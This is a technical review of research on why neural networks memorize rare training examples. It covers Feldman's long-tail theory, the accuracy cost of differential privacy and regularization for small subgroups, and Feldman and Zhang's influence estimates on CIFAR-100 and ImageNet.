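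For the people affected, absolute figures are more informative than proportional ones. The limit causes about 15 additional mistakes per 1,000 people in the larger group and 35 in the smaller one. A proportional measure can make a trivial loss look severe. If the larger group had 500,000 examples, the same limit would multiply its error by about six, but only from roughly one mistake in 7 million predictions to one in a million. Proportional increases are still useful for showing how much of a group's remaining error comes from the limit. That share is nearly half for the larger group and about a quarter for the smaller one. Most of the smaller group's mistakes come from a shortage of data, which a looser limit would not fix.

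### What happens as a group shrinks

Feldman says that the accuracy loss can be larger for smaller groups, but it isn't always. The results below come from applying the same formulas to smaller and smaller groups with 5,000 subpopulations.

| Examples from the group | Lowest possible error | Added by the limit (γ = ½) | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points | 80% |
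| 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points | 31% |
| 5,000 | 17.2% | 3.9 points | 23% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 4.3 points | 13% |
| 100 | 55% | 4.4 points | 8% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.0 points | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.8 points | 1% |

The loss more than doubles as the group shrinks from 50,000 to 10,000 examples, then hardly changes until the group has only a handful. Singletons mostly come from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, and in a Zipf distribution the subpopulations around any given frequency make up about the same share of the data. A smaller sample raises $1/n$, so its singletons come from more common subpopulations, but the total frequency of those subpopulations stays close to $1/H$, or 11%. The loss therefore levels off near 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points.

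This pattern doesn't hold at either end of the list. With 50,000 examples, $1/n$ is slightly below the frequency of the rarest subpopulation, so few subpopulations are still rare enough to appear just once. With a single example, $1/n$ is far above the frequency of even the most common subpopulation, which is 11%. The algorithm can then memorize only one label, which applies to just 2% of the group's future data on average. Even the best algorithm gets 88% of this group wrong, so a limit on memorization can't lower its accuracy much.

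When memorization is limited, a difference in group size produces a large difference in accuracy loss only if the larger group has enough data to cover most of its own rare kinds of cases. The loss differs by about a tenth between groups with 5,000 and 1,000 examples. If new kinds of cases keep appearing in both groups, as they might in large collections of photographs, the theory predicts nearly equal absolute losses.

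Adding subpopulations also increases the loss only up to a point. With 50,000 examples, the loss grows from 1.5 points for 5,000 subpopulations to 3.2 for 50,000, then falls to 2.8 for a million. When there are that many, most of the extra subpopulations don't appear in the training data, so a limit on memorization makes no difference to them.

### The cost of differential privacy

Feldman's Theorem 4.8 gives a similar bound for label differential privacy, a weaker form that protects only the labels. Under this form, changing one training label can raise the probability of any prediction on a given input to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its original value, plus δ. Full differential privacy implies this guarantee when neighboring datasets differ by the replacement of one example, so the bound also applies to full differential privacy of that kind. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label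 Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives online advertising as a use for label privacy, because the product description is public but whether someone clicked on the advertisement is private.

To see how it works, replace the label of a singleton with an arbitrary fixed one, such as "stork". With ten equally likely classes and no other clue, the resulting model predicts the true label with a probability of 0.1 on average. Restoring the true label can raise this to at most $0.1\,e^\varepsilon + \delta$. In general, the best guess without the label is correct with probability $1 - u_i$, and the theorem states that

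$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x_i \text{ seen once}} \mathrm{conf}_i\,\big(1 - e^{\varepsilon}(1-u_i) - \delta\big)\Big].$$

The fix for unpredictable labels also works here. When $\varepsilon = \ln 6$ (about 1.79) and δ is negligible, the minimum error on singletons with ten classes is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as for γ = ½, so all the figures for the two mixtures still apply. But the bound weakens quickly as ε grows. For equally likely labels, it falls to zero once $e^\varepsilon$ reaches the number of classes, at ε ≈ 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

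Privacy can still reduce accuracy when a bound is vacuous. Wu and colleagues prove that, when δ is zero, access to the training labels can raise the accuracy of predicting those labels by at most $1 - 2/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ over the best guess without them. At ε = 2.30 this limit is 0.82, so an algorithm still gets at least 8% of the singletons wrong in the ten-class example.

For equally likely labels, a short calculation gives a stronger result. Let $a$ be the average probability of predicting a singleton's training label. Each of the nine other predictions must keep at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability it would have if it matched the training label. Together they take up at least $9e^{-\varepsilon}a$ on average. The probabilities sum to 1, so $a(1 + 9e^{-\varepsilon})$ is at most 1, and

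$$\text{error on singletons} \;\ge\; 1 - a \;\ge\; \frac{9}{e^\varepsilon + 9}.$$

The minimum error on singletons is 60% at ε = 1.79 and 47% at ε = 2.30, where Feldman's bounds are 40% and zero. The match between ln 6 and γ = ½ is therefore between two bounds, and the privacy guarantee forces the higher error. At ε = 8, however, the minimum error on singletons is 0.3%, which would lower accuracy on the smaller group in Feldman's mixture by about 0.03 points.

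Larger losses at such loose settings must have another cause. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) likewise concludes that bounds based on group privacy are too weak to explain the losses of minority groups in practice. A likely cause is DP-SGD, the standard training method, which caps each example's gradient (its contribution to the weight update) and adds random noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyze DP-SGD in a simple two-layer network and find that both the cap and the noise weaken the memorization of patterns that help with unusual examples.

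### Subpopulations with a few examples

Strict privacy also affects subpopulations that appear several times, because it limits how much weight the algorithm can give each example. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that with ten equally likely classes, ε = 0.1 and a small δ, a private algorithm must get any subpopulation with five or fewer examples wrong at least 30% of the time.

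They measure unfairness as the error on a group of rare subpopulations minus the overall error. For any ε below 1.11, they show that this difference can exceed 50 percentage points even when the overall error is under 2.5%. The proof assumes an algorithm that makes no mistakes on subpopulations seen more than once. The difference includes errors on subpopulations that never appear in the training data, where an algorithm without privacy fails too, so it doesn't measure the effect of privacy alone.

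In an example from the same paper, an algorithm flips each of 100,000 two-class labels with a probability of 47.5%, then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. Eight common subpopulations make up 80% of the data, and 100,000 rare ones share the rest. The common ones have about 10,000 examples each, enough for the vote to be reliable. Each rare one appears 0.2 times on average, and the algorithm gets nearly half of the rare group wrong. But 82% of the rare subpopulations never appear in the data, so an algorithm without privacy would still get 41% of that group wrong, and privacy accounts for only about 9 percentage points of the error.

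Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extremely strict privacy can narrow the accuracy gap between groups, because the algorithm then fails on common subpopulations too. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a limit on memorization is harmless.

### Different limits for different groups

Feldman suggests evening out the accuracy losses by regularizing or compressing less for the groups that lose most, or by giving them a larger ε. In the mixture with unequal sizes, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.73 for the smaller group alone would cut its loss from 3.5 points to 1.5, the same as the larger group's. This trade is uncomfortable because members of the smaller group would get better predictions but weaker privacy protection. Feldman adds the condition that the gain in accuracy must justify the added risk.

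Private training can use a separate ε for each group. *Have it your way* (2023) describes a method in which people state how much privacy they want, and the model builder or an ethics committee translates their preferences into values of ε. Letting people choose is easier to defend than giving a minority weaker protection because its data are scarce.

Other methods keep one overall privacy guarantee but vary how DP-SGD treats each group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adjusts both the sampling rate and the cap on gradients to help the worst-performing group. It also notes that under a fixed privacy budget, the most a group can contribute to a training step is proportional to its number of examples, so larger groups can still outweigh a very small one. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) instead uses separate caps to even out the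 risk of leaks, with tighter caps for groups that contribute more to the model's updates. If a rare group's examples make large contributions, the tighter cap would reduce the memorization that the group's accuracy depends on.

Any such scheme must also identify which groups need a looser limit, and a group's size does not reliably predict this. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, into subpopulations using two sets of 11 attributes. The subpopulations had similar sizes in both divisions, but private training caused a large accuracy gap for the small ones in only one division.

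## Whether the result holds in more realistic models

In the basic model, the heron seen from below can recur exactly, but real photographs never do. Two pictures of the same bird from the same angle still differ in thousands of pixels, so a model's prediction on one picture has practically no effect on its test error. Feldman points out that reversing a trained classifier's answers on only the training images would not change its accuracy on new ones. Fitting an example therefore affects test accuracy only if it also changes predictions on similar inputs.

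### Coupling

To cover photographs, Feldman replaces each point with a subpopulation of inputs. The subpopulations do not overlap, or overlap too rarely to make much difference. The frequencies and labels come from the same random process as before.

The new assumption is coupling, which means that an algorithm treats a training example much as it treats other members of the same subpopulation. Let $x$ belong to a subpopulation with $\ell$ training examples, and let $x'$ be a random member of it. The algorithm is coupled with strength $\lambda_\ell$ if

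$$\mathrm{TV}\big(h(x),\, h(x')\big) \le 1 - \lambda_\ell .$$

Here $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ stand for the distributions of the predicted labels over repeated training runs. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. At $\lambda_\ell = 1$ the two distributions are identical, and at $\lambda_\ell = 0$ there is no restriction. Theorem 3.2 then states that

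$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \lambda_\ell\, \tau_\ell\, m_\ell\Big],$$

where $m_\ell$ now counts subpopulations with $\ell$ training examples, each weighted by the share of those examples that the algorithm gets wrong.

The theorem uses $\tau_\ell$, so it needs the same repair as the basic one. Its bound is also stronger than the definition supports. The theorem states that an algorithm that gets a singleton wrong with probability $e$ also gets at least $\lambda_1 e$ of the subpopulation wrong. This would follow if every trained model that errs on the singleton erred on at least a share $\lambda_1$ of the subpopulation. But the definition compares averages over training runs, so it guarantees an error of only $e - (1 - \lambda_1)$. For example, an algorithm could get the training picture wrong in half of its runs and every other member right in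 all of them. Its coupling would be 0.5 and its error on the subpopulation would be zero, whereas the theorem implies an error of at least 0.25.

The two expressions agree when $\lambda_1 = 1$, but the difference matters for algorithms that fit a singleton only some of the time. With ten classes and a memorization limit of γ = ½, the minimum error on singletons was 40%. A coupling of 0.8 then guarantees an error of at least 20% on the rest of the subpopulation, compared with the theorem's 32%, and a coupling of 0.6 guarantees no error above zero. The unequal losses calculated for small and varied subgroups therefore apply to photographs only if coupling is strong.

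### Which algorithms are coupled

A nearest-neighbor rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If every input is closer to all members of its own subpopulation than to any input outside it, one training example determines the prediction for its whole subpopulation, and the coupling is 1. If the subpopulations are less clearly separated and an example changes the predictions for only 60% of its subpopulation, the coupling is about 0.6.

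Feldman's Theorem 3.5 covers linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the input's features. It applies to algorithms whose weights are a combination of the training examples and which separate those examples by at least half of the widest possible margin. Members of the same subpopulation must have a cosine similarity of at least some $c$, and each example must have a cosine similarity of at most $c^2/(8\sqrt{n})$ with any combination of examples from other subpopulations. A new member of a singleton's subpopulation then gets its score almost entirely from that singleton, so the classifier treats the two alike. If these conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta^2$ for the training set plus one new example from each singleton's subpopulation, then $\lambda_1$ is at least $1-\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$.

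The second condition is severe: with 50,000 examples and $c$ = ½, the permitted similarity is 0.00014. Pictures of herons and storks taken from below are surely more similar than that. Feldman notes that the conditions cannot hold unless the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. In his illustration, which places clusters randomly, about $n^2$ dimensions suffice, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

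There is no such theorem for deep networks. Feldman argues that they are "likely" to be coupled because they resemble both nearest-neighbor rules and linear classifiers in their last hidden layer, the internal representation just before the output. This is plausible, but Theorem 3.5 gives it little support, because the last layer of a typical image network has at most a few thousand features, far fewer than the number of training examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether fitting one picture changes a network's predictions on similar pictures.

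### Rare clusters, noise and small networks

Later papers analyze specific algorithms on specific kinds of data, so they don't need to assume coupling. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) places three round Gaussian clusters on a line. The middle cluster is the positive class. Typical negatives lie on one side of it and atypical negatives, such as a negative film review with many words of praise, lie on the other. The linear classifier fits one Gaussian to each class and can split the line at only one point. If a share $1-p$ of the negatives is atypical, its error stays near $(1-p)/2$ however far apart the clusters are. The error of a nonlinear classifier that fits two Gaussians to the negative class falls toward zero as the clusters move apart. With 10% atypical negatives and neighboring centers four standard deviations apart, the linear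 classifier's error is 8.1% and the nonlinear classifier's is 2.8% when both are given the true centers.

This result is more about capacity than memorization. In the standard simulation of 7,000 examples, about 350 come from the atypical cluster, so removing any one of them would hardly change the prediction on that example, and its memorization score would be near zero. The scores become high only when the cluster has just one or two examples, and then the nonlinear classifier's advantage shrinks to about $1/n$. A large accuracy loss would require many such clusters, as in Feldman's long tail, but this model has just one.

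The regression model of Cheng and colleagues has no clusters. In the case described earlier, where the noise variance was 0.01, the best estimator fits nearly all the noise. But by their formulas, an estimator whose training error equals the noise variance can have a prediction error only 0.0017 above the minimum of 0.51, an increase of 0.3%. The smallest possible increase then grows roughly in proportion to the training error. If the noise and the true parameters are Gaussian, this holds for practically any estimator, linear or not. Fitting noise can therefore be necessary for the best accuracy and still make almost no practical difference. The 7-percentage-point loss in Feldman's main example, by contrast, depends on the long tail.

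Neither of these analyses involves a neural network. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) studies a small network trained by gradient descent. Each input combines a fixed feature that identifies its class with random noise. Earlier analyses of such networks gave every class the same kind of noise and found that fitting the noise does harm once it is strong enough relative to the feature. Xu and Chen let the noise differ between classes, as handwritten 3s vary in different ways from handwritten 7s. When the network fits this noise, it learns the directions in which each class varies, which helps it classify unusual members.

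For unusual inputs of class $k$, they bound the test error by a sum of terms $\exp(-c L^2\, \Gamma_{k,j})$, one for each other class $j$, where $c$ is a constant, $L$ measures how unusual the inputs are, and

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{n_k\, \|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\, \|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, and the matrix $A_k$ determines the noise pattern in that class. The norm in the denominator measures how much the patterns of the two classes overlap. The bound applies when these ratios are large. If they are small and the class feature is also weak, the test error cannot fall below a fixed constant.

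Because $n_j$ is in the denominator, adding examples to one class weakens the guarantee for the others. For instance, if the exponent is −4, doubling $n_j$ raises the term from 1.8% to 13.5%. Xu and Chen conclude that a larger majority can hurt a minority's unusual cases. That may be true, but a weaker upper bound doesn't show that the error itself rises. Their definition of "unusual" also favors the network, since it selects inputs whose noise strongly activates the neurons for the correct class. They do not compare the network with the best algorithm that leaves the noise unfitted, so they show that memorization can help, but not that it is necessary.

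### From labels to whole examples

A classifier could fit the heron's label and discard most of the photograph. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) describe tasks where this is impossible. In one task, each example is a string of $d$ bits, and the algorithm must identify which subpopulation a new string comes from. Each subpopulation fixes the bits at a small set of positions, and the other bits are random. When $d$ is 10,000, a few hundred fixed positions are enough to match a new string to a single earlier one. But one example does not show which positions are fixed, so the algorithm also has to retain a great deal of information about the random bits.

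To measure this, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the true distribution $P$ but has not seen the dataset $X$. They calculate how much the trained model $M$ reduces the observer's uncertainty $H$ about the data, in bits:

$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P).$$

Any algorithm with nearly optimal accuracy on these tasks must retain a number of bits proportional to $nd$, the size of the whole dataset. In another task, where the algorithm predicts the next bit of a noisy string, it must encode a sizable subset of the examples almost completely. The result also holds without a long tail. If there are as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons, which is enough for the proof.

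Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regression and neural networks on synthetic data from the first task. They recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average by querying the trained models. The theorem does not guarantee that an attacker could do this efficiently. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images or language. They expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption, provided each example mixes useful and irrelevant details and the algorithm can't distinguish between them.

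More data reduces the need to retain details. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, consider the problem of telling members of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian cluster from background points. With $k$ examples of the cluster, an accurate algorithm must retain about $d/k$ bits of irrelevant information, so it must retain about a fifth as much with five examples as with one. For the bit-string clusters the requirement is about $d/4^k$ bits, so going from one example to five cuts it by a factor of about 256. In a mixture of clusters, those with the fewest examples add the most to the total, so the privacy risk is greatest for the rare cases that depend most on memorization.

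### Rare features in new combinations

In Feldman's model, fitting a singleton helps only on its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that the benefit can extend to combinations of features that never occurred in training. They study linear regression in which each input contains a few features from a long list, and the $i$-th feature appears with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Most examples contain at most one rare feature. The model can learn the effects of the common features from examples with no rare ones. Subtracting these effects from the output of an example with one rare feature leaves the effect of that feature, even if it appeared only once. The model can then predict the output for an input with two rare features that it never saw together. If the outputs are noisy, each feature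 seen once adds an error of about the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proofs require α > 1 without noise and α > 2 with noise, which excludes the Zipf distribution (α = 1). Errors were larger in simulations at α = 1. Zhou and colleagues explain that tail features at this value are frequent enough to disrupt the pattern of one rare feature per example.

They also trained neural networks to add handwritten digits. Each of the 32,000 training samples consisted of three digits from the MNIST collection, and the network had to predict their sum. The digits followed a Zipf distribution, with 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights and a varying number of nines. Every test sample contained at least one nine, mostly in combinations that were absent from training. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well, while a network that mixed the three images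 from its first layer onward did much worse.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They gave the characters values from 0 to 9 and included one picture of each exactly once in the training data. Each test sample contained two of these pictures. The table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay.

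| How the network combines the pictures | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate predictions | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the first three networks could compute new sums using a value they had seen once. With weight decay, their losses were roughly 5 to 16 times higher. The fourth did badly either way, so memorization helped only when the network's design let it reuse what it had memorized. The test is easy, however, because it reuses the training pictures, so the network has to recall values and add them but doesn't have to recognize a new drawing of the same character. Strong weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so memorization may not account for the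 whole difference in loss.

### Label noise, outside knowledge and pretrained features

Fitting rare examples is less useful if their labels are often wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing theory doesn't distinguish unusual but valid examples from mislabeled ones. It argues that fitting the valid ones can make a model fairer, while fitting the mislabeled ones harms robustness and privacy. This objection doesn't apply within Feldman's model, where an algorithm that sees a single example cannot tell which kind it is. In practice, a developer often can, by paying for a second opinion on the label. Cheng and colleagues also note that benchmark creators often left out examples on which annotators disagreed. Fitting may therefore look safer on benchmarks than it is elsewhere.

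The pattern of labeling mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the rest of the data gives no clue, and 60% of rare examples have wrong labels. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the observed label is still right 40% of the time, compared with about 7% for each alternative, so fitting it is still best. But suppose annotators routinely label herons photographed from below as storks, so that most "stork" labels on such pictures are wrong. The best prediction for those pictures is then "heron", and fitting the "stork" label lowers accuracy. Systematic mistakes like this seem most likely in the subgroups that annotators know least about, so the argument for memorization is weaker there.

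Outside knowledge can also reduce the need to memorize. Brown and colleagues point out that an algorithm that knew the exact distribution would not need the training data at all. Developers never know the exact distribution, but they often have a lot of unlabeled data, which shows how common different kinds of examples are. In the earlier example, half the data is rare cases and half is outliers, and there are 50,000 labeled photographs. If developers added 5 million unlabeled photographs, each rare case would appear among them about 100 times, while a given outlier would almost certainly not appear. An algorithm that could group similar photographs could then ignore about 25,000 outliers with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would still have to memorize the labels of about 9,200 rare cases.

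Knowledge that makes the labels themselves predictable does more to reduce the need for memorization. Feldman's argument requires that the rest of the data does not predict a rare example's label. Features pretrained on a different, usually much larger dataset can make that label predictable. If they place the heron seen from below next to ordinary herons, the ordinary herons predict its label and little is left to memorize. In the ten-class Zipf example with 50,000 points, the best guess at a singleton's label was wrong 90% of the time. If better features reduced that to 20%, the accuracy lost by ignoring singletons would fall from 7.2 percentage points to 1.6, and Feldman's bound for a memorization limit of γ = ½ would be zero.

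Feldman and colleagues argue that data still form a long tail of clusters in the feature space of a modern model. They may well be right, but rarity reduces accuracy only slightly when neighboring clusters predict the right label. A more serious concern is that the pretraining data may lack the same rare cases. In that case, the features would help least with the subgroups that need them most. If the pretraining data do include those cases, memorization may still occur, but during pretraining.

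Bolatov and colleagues ran a small test on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, using 6,920 sentences from film reviews. They trained one version by adjusting only the top layer, which kept the pretrained features fixed, and another by adjusting all 66 million weights. The version with fixed features had the higher error. When they removed the training sentences with the highest estimated memorization scores, the gap narrowed slightly. This fits the theory and suggests that the pretrained features left some rare reviews unpredictable. But adjusting all the weights also improves the features for ordinary reviews, which could explain most of the gap. DistilBERT is also very small by current standards.

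## Measuring memorization in image datasets

If Feldman's theory describes real networks, fitting the label of a rare training picture should make a network more accurate on new pictures that resemble it. To test this, Feldman and Zhang measured influence, the change in accuracy on one test example that comes from including one training example. For training example $i$ and test example $(x'_j, y'_j)$, the influence is

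$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

Suppose 60% of networks trained with an image of a heron seen from below recognize a second heron seen from that angle, compared with 20% of networks trained without that image. The first image's influence on the second is then 0.40. A training example's memorization score is its influence on itself.

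### Why leaving out one example at a time is impractical

The definition can be applied directly by removing one example, retraining the network several times and counting how often it still gets the label right. Each run gives one right or wrong answer, so a precise estimate takes many runs. If networks get a picture right about half the time, 25 runs give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1. A dataset of 50,000 pictures would then need 1.25 million runs. One run on CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training pictures in each of 100 classes, took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, all the runs would take one processor about 570 years, and most influences would still be too small to detect with errors of 0.1.

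In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) describe a smaller attempt of this kind on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained many networks, each without one training digit, and found no statistically significant change in the predictions on any test digit. Feldman and Zhang later found 35 influential pairs in MNIST, so the effect does exist there. But at most 35 of the 60,000 training digits belong to such a pair, so leaving out one digit at a time would nearly always remove a digit that does not.

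### The subsampling estimator

Feldman and Zhang's solution uses every trained network to measure every example at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it from scratch.
2. Repeat with a new random subset each time, for 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100.
3. For each training example, sort the networks into those that had it in their subset and those that did not. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 had it and 1,200 did not.
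4. Subtract the accuracy of the second set of networks on that example from the accuracy of the first. The result is the estimated memorization score. The same subtraction on a test example gives the estimated influence.

Because each network gets a random set of examples, the method works like a randomized trial of all 50,000 examples in parallel. The number of runs needed depends only on the required precision, not on the size of the dataset. The standard deviation of an estimate is at most 0.024 with 2,000 runs and 0.017 with 4,000. The CIFAR-100 runs would take less than two years in total on one processor, and the ImageNet runs would take roughly 11 years on a machine with eight.

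The estimator measures memorization in a training set 30% smaller than the real one. Networks trained on these subsets of CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with about 76% for the full set, so more labels were unpredictable. A picture with exactly one close match in the full training set, and no other clue to its label, has a true score near zero because the match remains when the picture is removed. But the match is missing from 30% of the subsets, so the estimated score is about 0.3. With two close matches, it would be about 0.09. Feldman and Zhang call their estimates essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out values. That is fair for singletons, but a picture with a score of 0.3 may not be a singleton.

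### How much the networks memorized

About 32% of ImageNet's training images have an estimated memorization score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images score above 0.25. Few MNIST digits have high scores, which fits a dataset with little variation and 6,000 examples per class. Images with scores near 1 are a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled examples, while those with scores near 0 are mostly typical.

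Removing the 32% of ImageNet pictures with high memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The pictures that networks memorize therefore contribute more to accuracy than average, even though some have wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing the random set does less harm because most of its pictures are easy and add nothing. This can explain only part of the result. A random set contains about 32% of the highly memorized pictures, so if only those mattered and their effects added up, removing it would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points. Pictures with low scores must also matter when many are removed together, perhaps because some small clusters then lose all their members.

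### Test images that depend on one training image

The theory predicts more specifically that many memorized examples each help with a few similar new ones. To find such cases, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
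|---|---|---|---|
| Influential pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

An influence of 0.15 is more than six standard deviations from zero even on ImageNet, so noise alone would produce practically no such pairs among its roughly 64 million same-class pairs. Noise does affect which borderline pairs pass the threshold. Feldman and Zhang ran the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time, and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

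In all three datasets, roughly 90% or more of the affected test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang consider this important because an algorithm cannot tell singletons from outliers. However, the threshold contributes to the pattern. If any one of three training images is enough to predict a test image, removing one matters only when the other two are also missing from the subset, which happens 9% of the time. Each image's influence is then at most 0.09, which is below the threshold, so the search misses all three. The search can therefore detect little except test images with one or two close matches in the training data.

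Feldman and Zhang then removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images are 8.88% of the test set but account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removal evidently had little effect on accuracy for the rest of the test set.

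The loss of 2.5 points measures how much accuracy on one test set comes from matches between memorized training images and test images. It does not measure the general value of these training images, because Feldman and Zhang selected them for their effect on this test set. On a fresh test set, they would match fewer pictures, and other memorized images would match instead.

The same figures provide a rough check on the theory's assumptions. Feldman's numerical examples assume completely unpredictable labels, and his extension to photographs requires strong coupling, meaning that a network treats a training image and others from its subpopulation alike. Networks trained without the influential images still classified 45% of the affected test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes, so these labels were substantially predictable from the rest of the data. With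 the influential images included, accuracy on the affected test images was 72%. If the networks fitted nearly all the training images, as they usually do, and each influential image belongs to the same subpopulation as the test image it affects, the average coupling can be at most about 0.72. Memorization improved accuracy on these images, as the theory predicts, but by less than in its idealized cases.

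### Near-duplicates

Some of the benefit of memorization comes from flaws in the datasets. Feldman and Zhang inspected the influential pairs and found that influences above 0.4 nearly always involve near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. A network that memorizes the label of a training picture will do well on an almost identical test picture, but this is weak evidence of how it handles unusual pictures with no near-duplicate in the training set.

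More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4. The two pictures in those pairs look very similar but mostly do not come from the same series. Near-duplicates therefore make up at most about a fifth of the pairs, although they contribute more than a fifth of the effect because their influences are larger. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports that suppressing memorization did less damage on ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 without the duplicates, which suggests that duplicates inflate the measured benefit of memorization.

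### From removing examples to limiting memorization

Regularization, pruning and private training can leave some labels unfitted, but they don't remove examples from the training set. In Feldman's basic model, leaving a singleton unfitted is equivalent to removing it, because an unfitted point has no other use. In a real network, a picture with an unfitted label could still improve the features that the network uses for other pictures, so removal might overstate the accuracy loss from leaving the label unfitted. Removal might also understate the loss from a method that limits memorization, because the method could damage the network in other ways. The CIFAR-100 result is some evidence that any overstatement is small, since nearly all the loss fell on the matched test images, but it provides no information about this other damage.

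Feldman and Zhang conclude that limits on memorization will disproportionately affect underrepresented subpopulations. They infer this from the theory and the influential pairs, and cite separate work on differential privacy. In their own experiments, they do not report accuracy for demographic subgroups or compare large classes with small ones. CIFAR-100 could not show an effect of class size because every class has the same number of training images.

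As expected, the share of affected test images is higher in datasets with fewer training pictures per class. It is 0.33% for MNIST (about 6,000 pictures per class), 2.92% for ImageNet (about 1,280) and 8.88% for CIFAR-100 (500). This is weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in picture size, difficulty and number of duplicates. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) varied the number of classes within one dataset, Tiny ImageNet. Both the average memorization score and the share of examples above 0.25 rose with the number of classes. The paper calls the 0.25 threshold "rather arbitrary", but its main experiments showed the same general trends at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

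### Earlier measures of atypical examples

Before these experiments, Carlini and colleagues had tried to identify atypical examples without measuring memorization directly. They ranked the pictures in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by five measures of how well the dataset represents each one:

- how large a change to the picture's pixels it takes to alter the prediction
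- how far the prediction moves when the network continues training on other data
- how well networks of different sizes agree about the picture
- how confident those networks are
- how strict a privacy guarantee can be before networks stop classifying the picture reliably

The five rankings were strongly correlated, and they matched human judgment. In a study with 400 people, participants saw nine random pictures from one class and picked the best or worst example. The pictures they picked as worst mostly ranked low on the five measures. When 50 participants saw the same nine pictures, agreement was 80% on the worst example and 27% on the best, compared with 11% expected by chance.

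Carlini and colleagues learned most from pictures on which the measures disagreed. The networks classified some of these with high confidence, but a small change to the pixels altered the prediction, and private training failed on them. These "memorized exceptions" included shirts that looked like dresses or shorts, along with ambiguous and mislabeled items. Other pictures scored well on every measure except private training. These "uncommon submodes" included all the 1s with serifs in MNIST's training set. The survey by Li and colleagues recommends such checks to separate rare but valid examples from errors. The checks should work better for patterns shared by several examples, like the serif 1s, than for one-of-a-kind examples.

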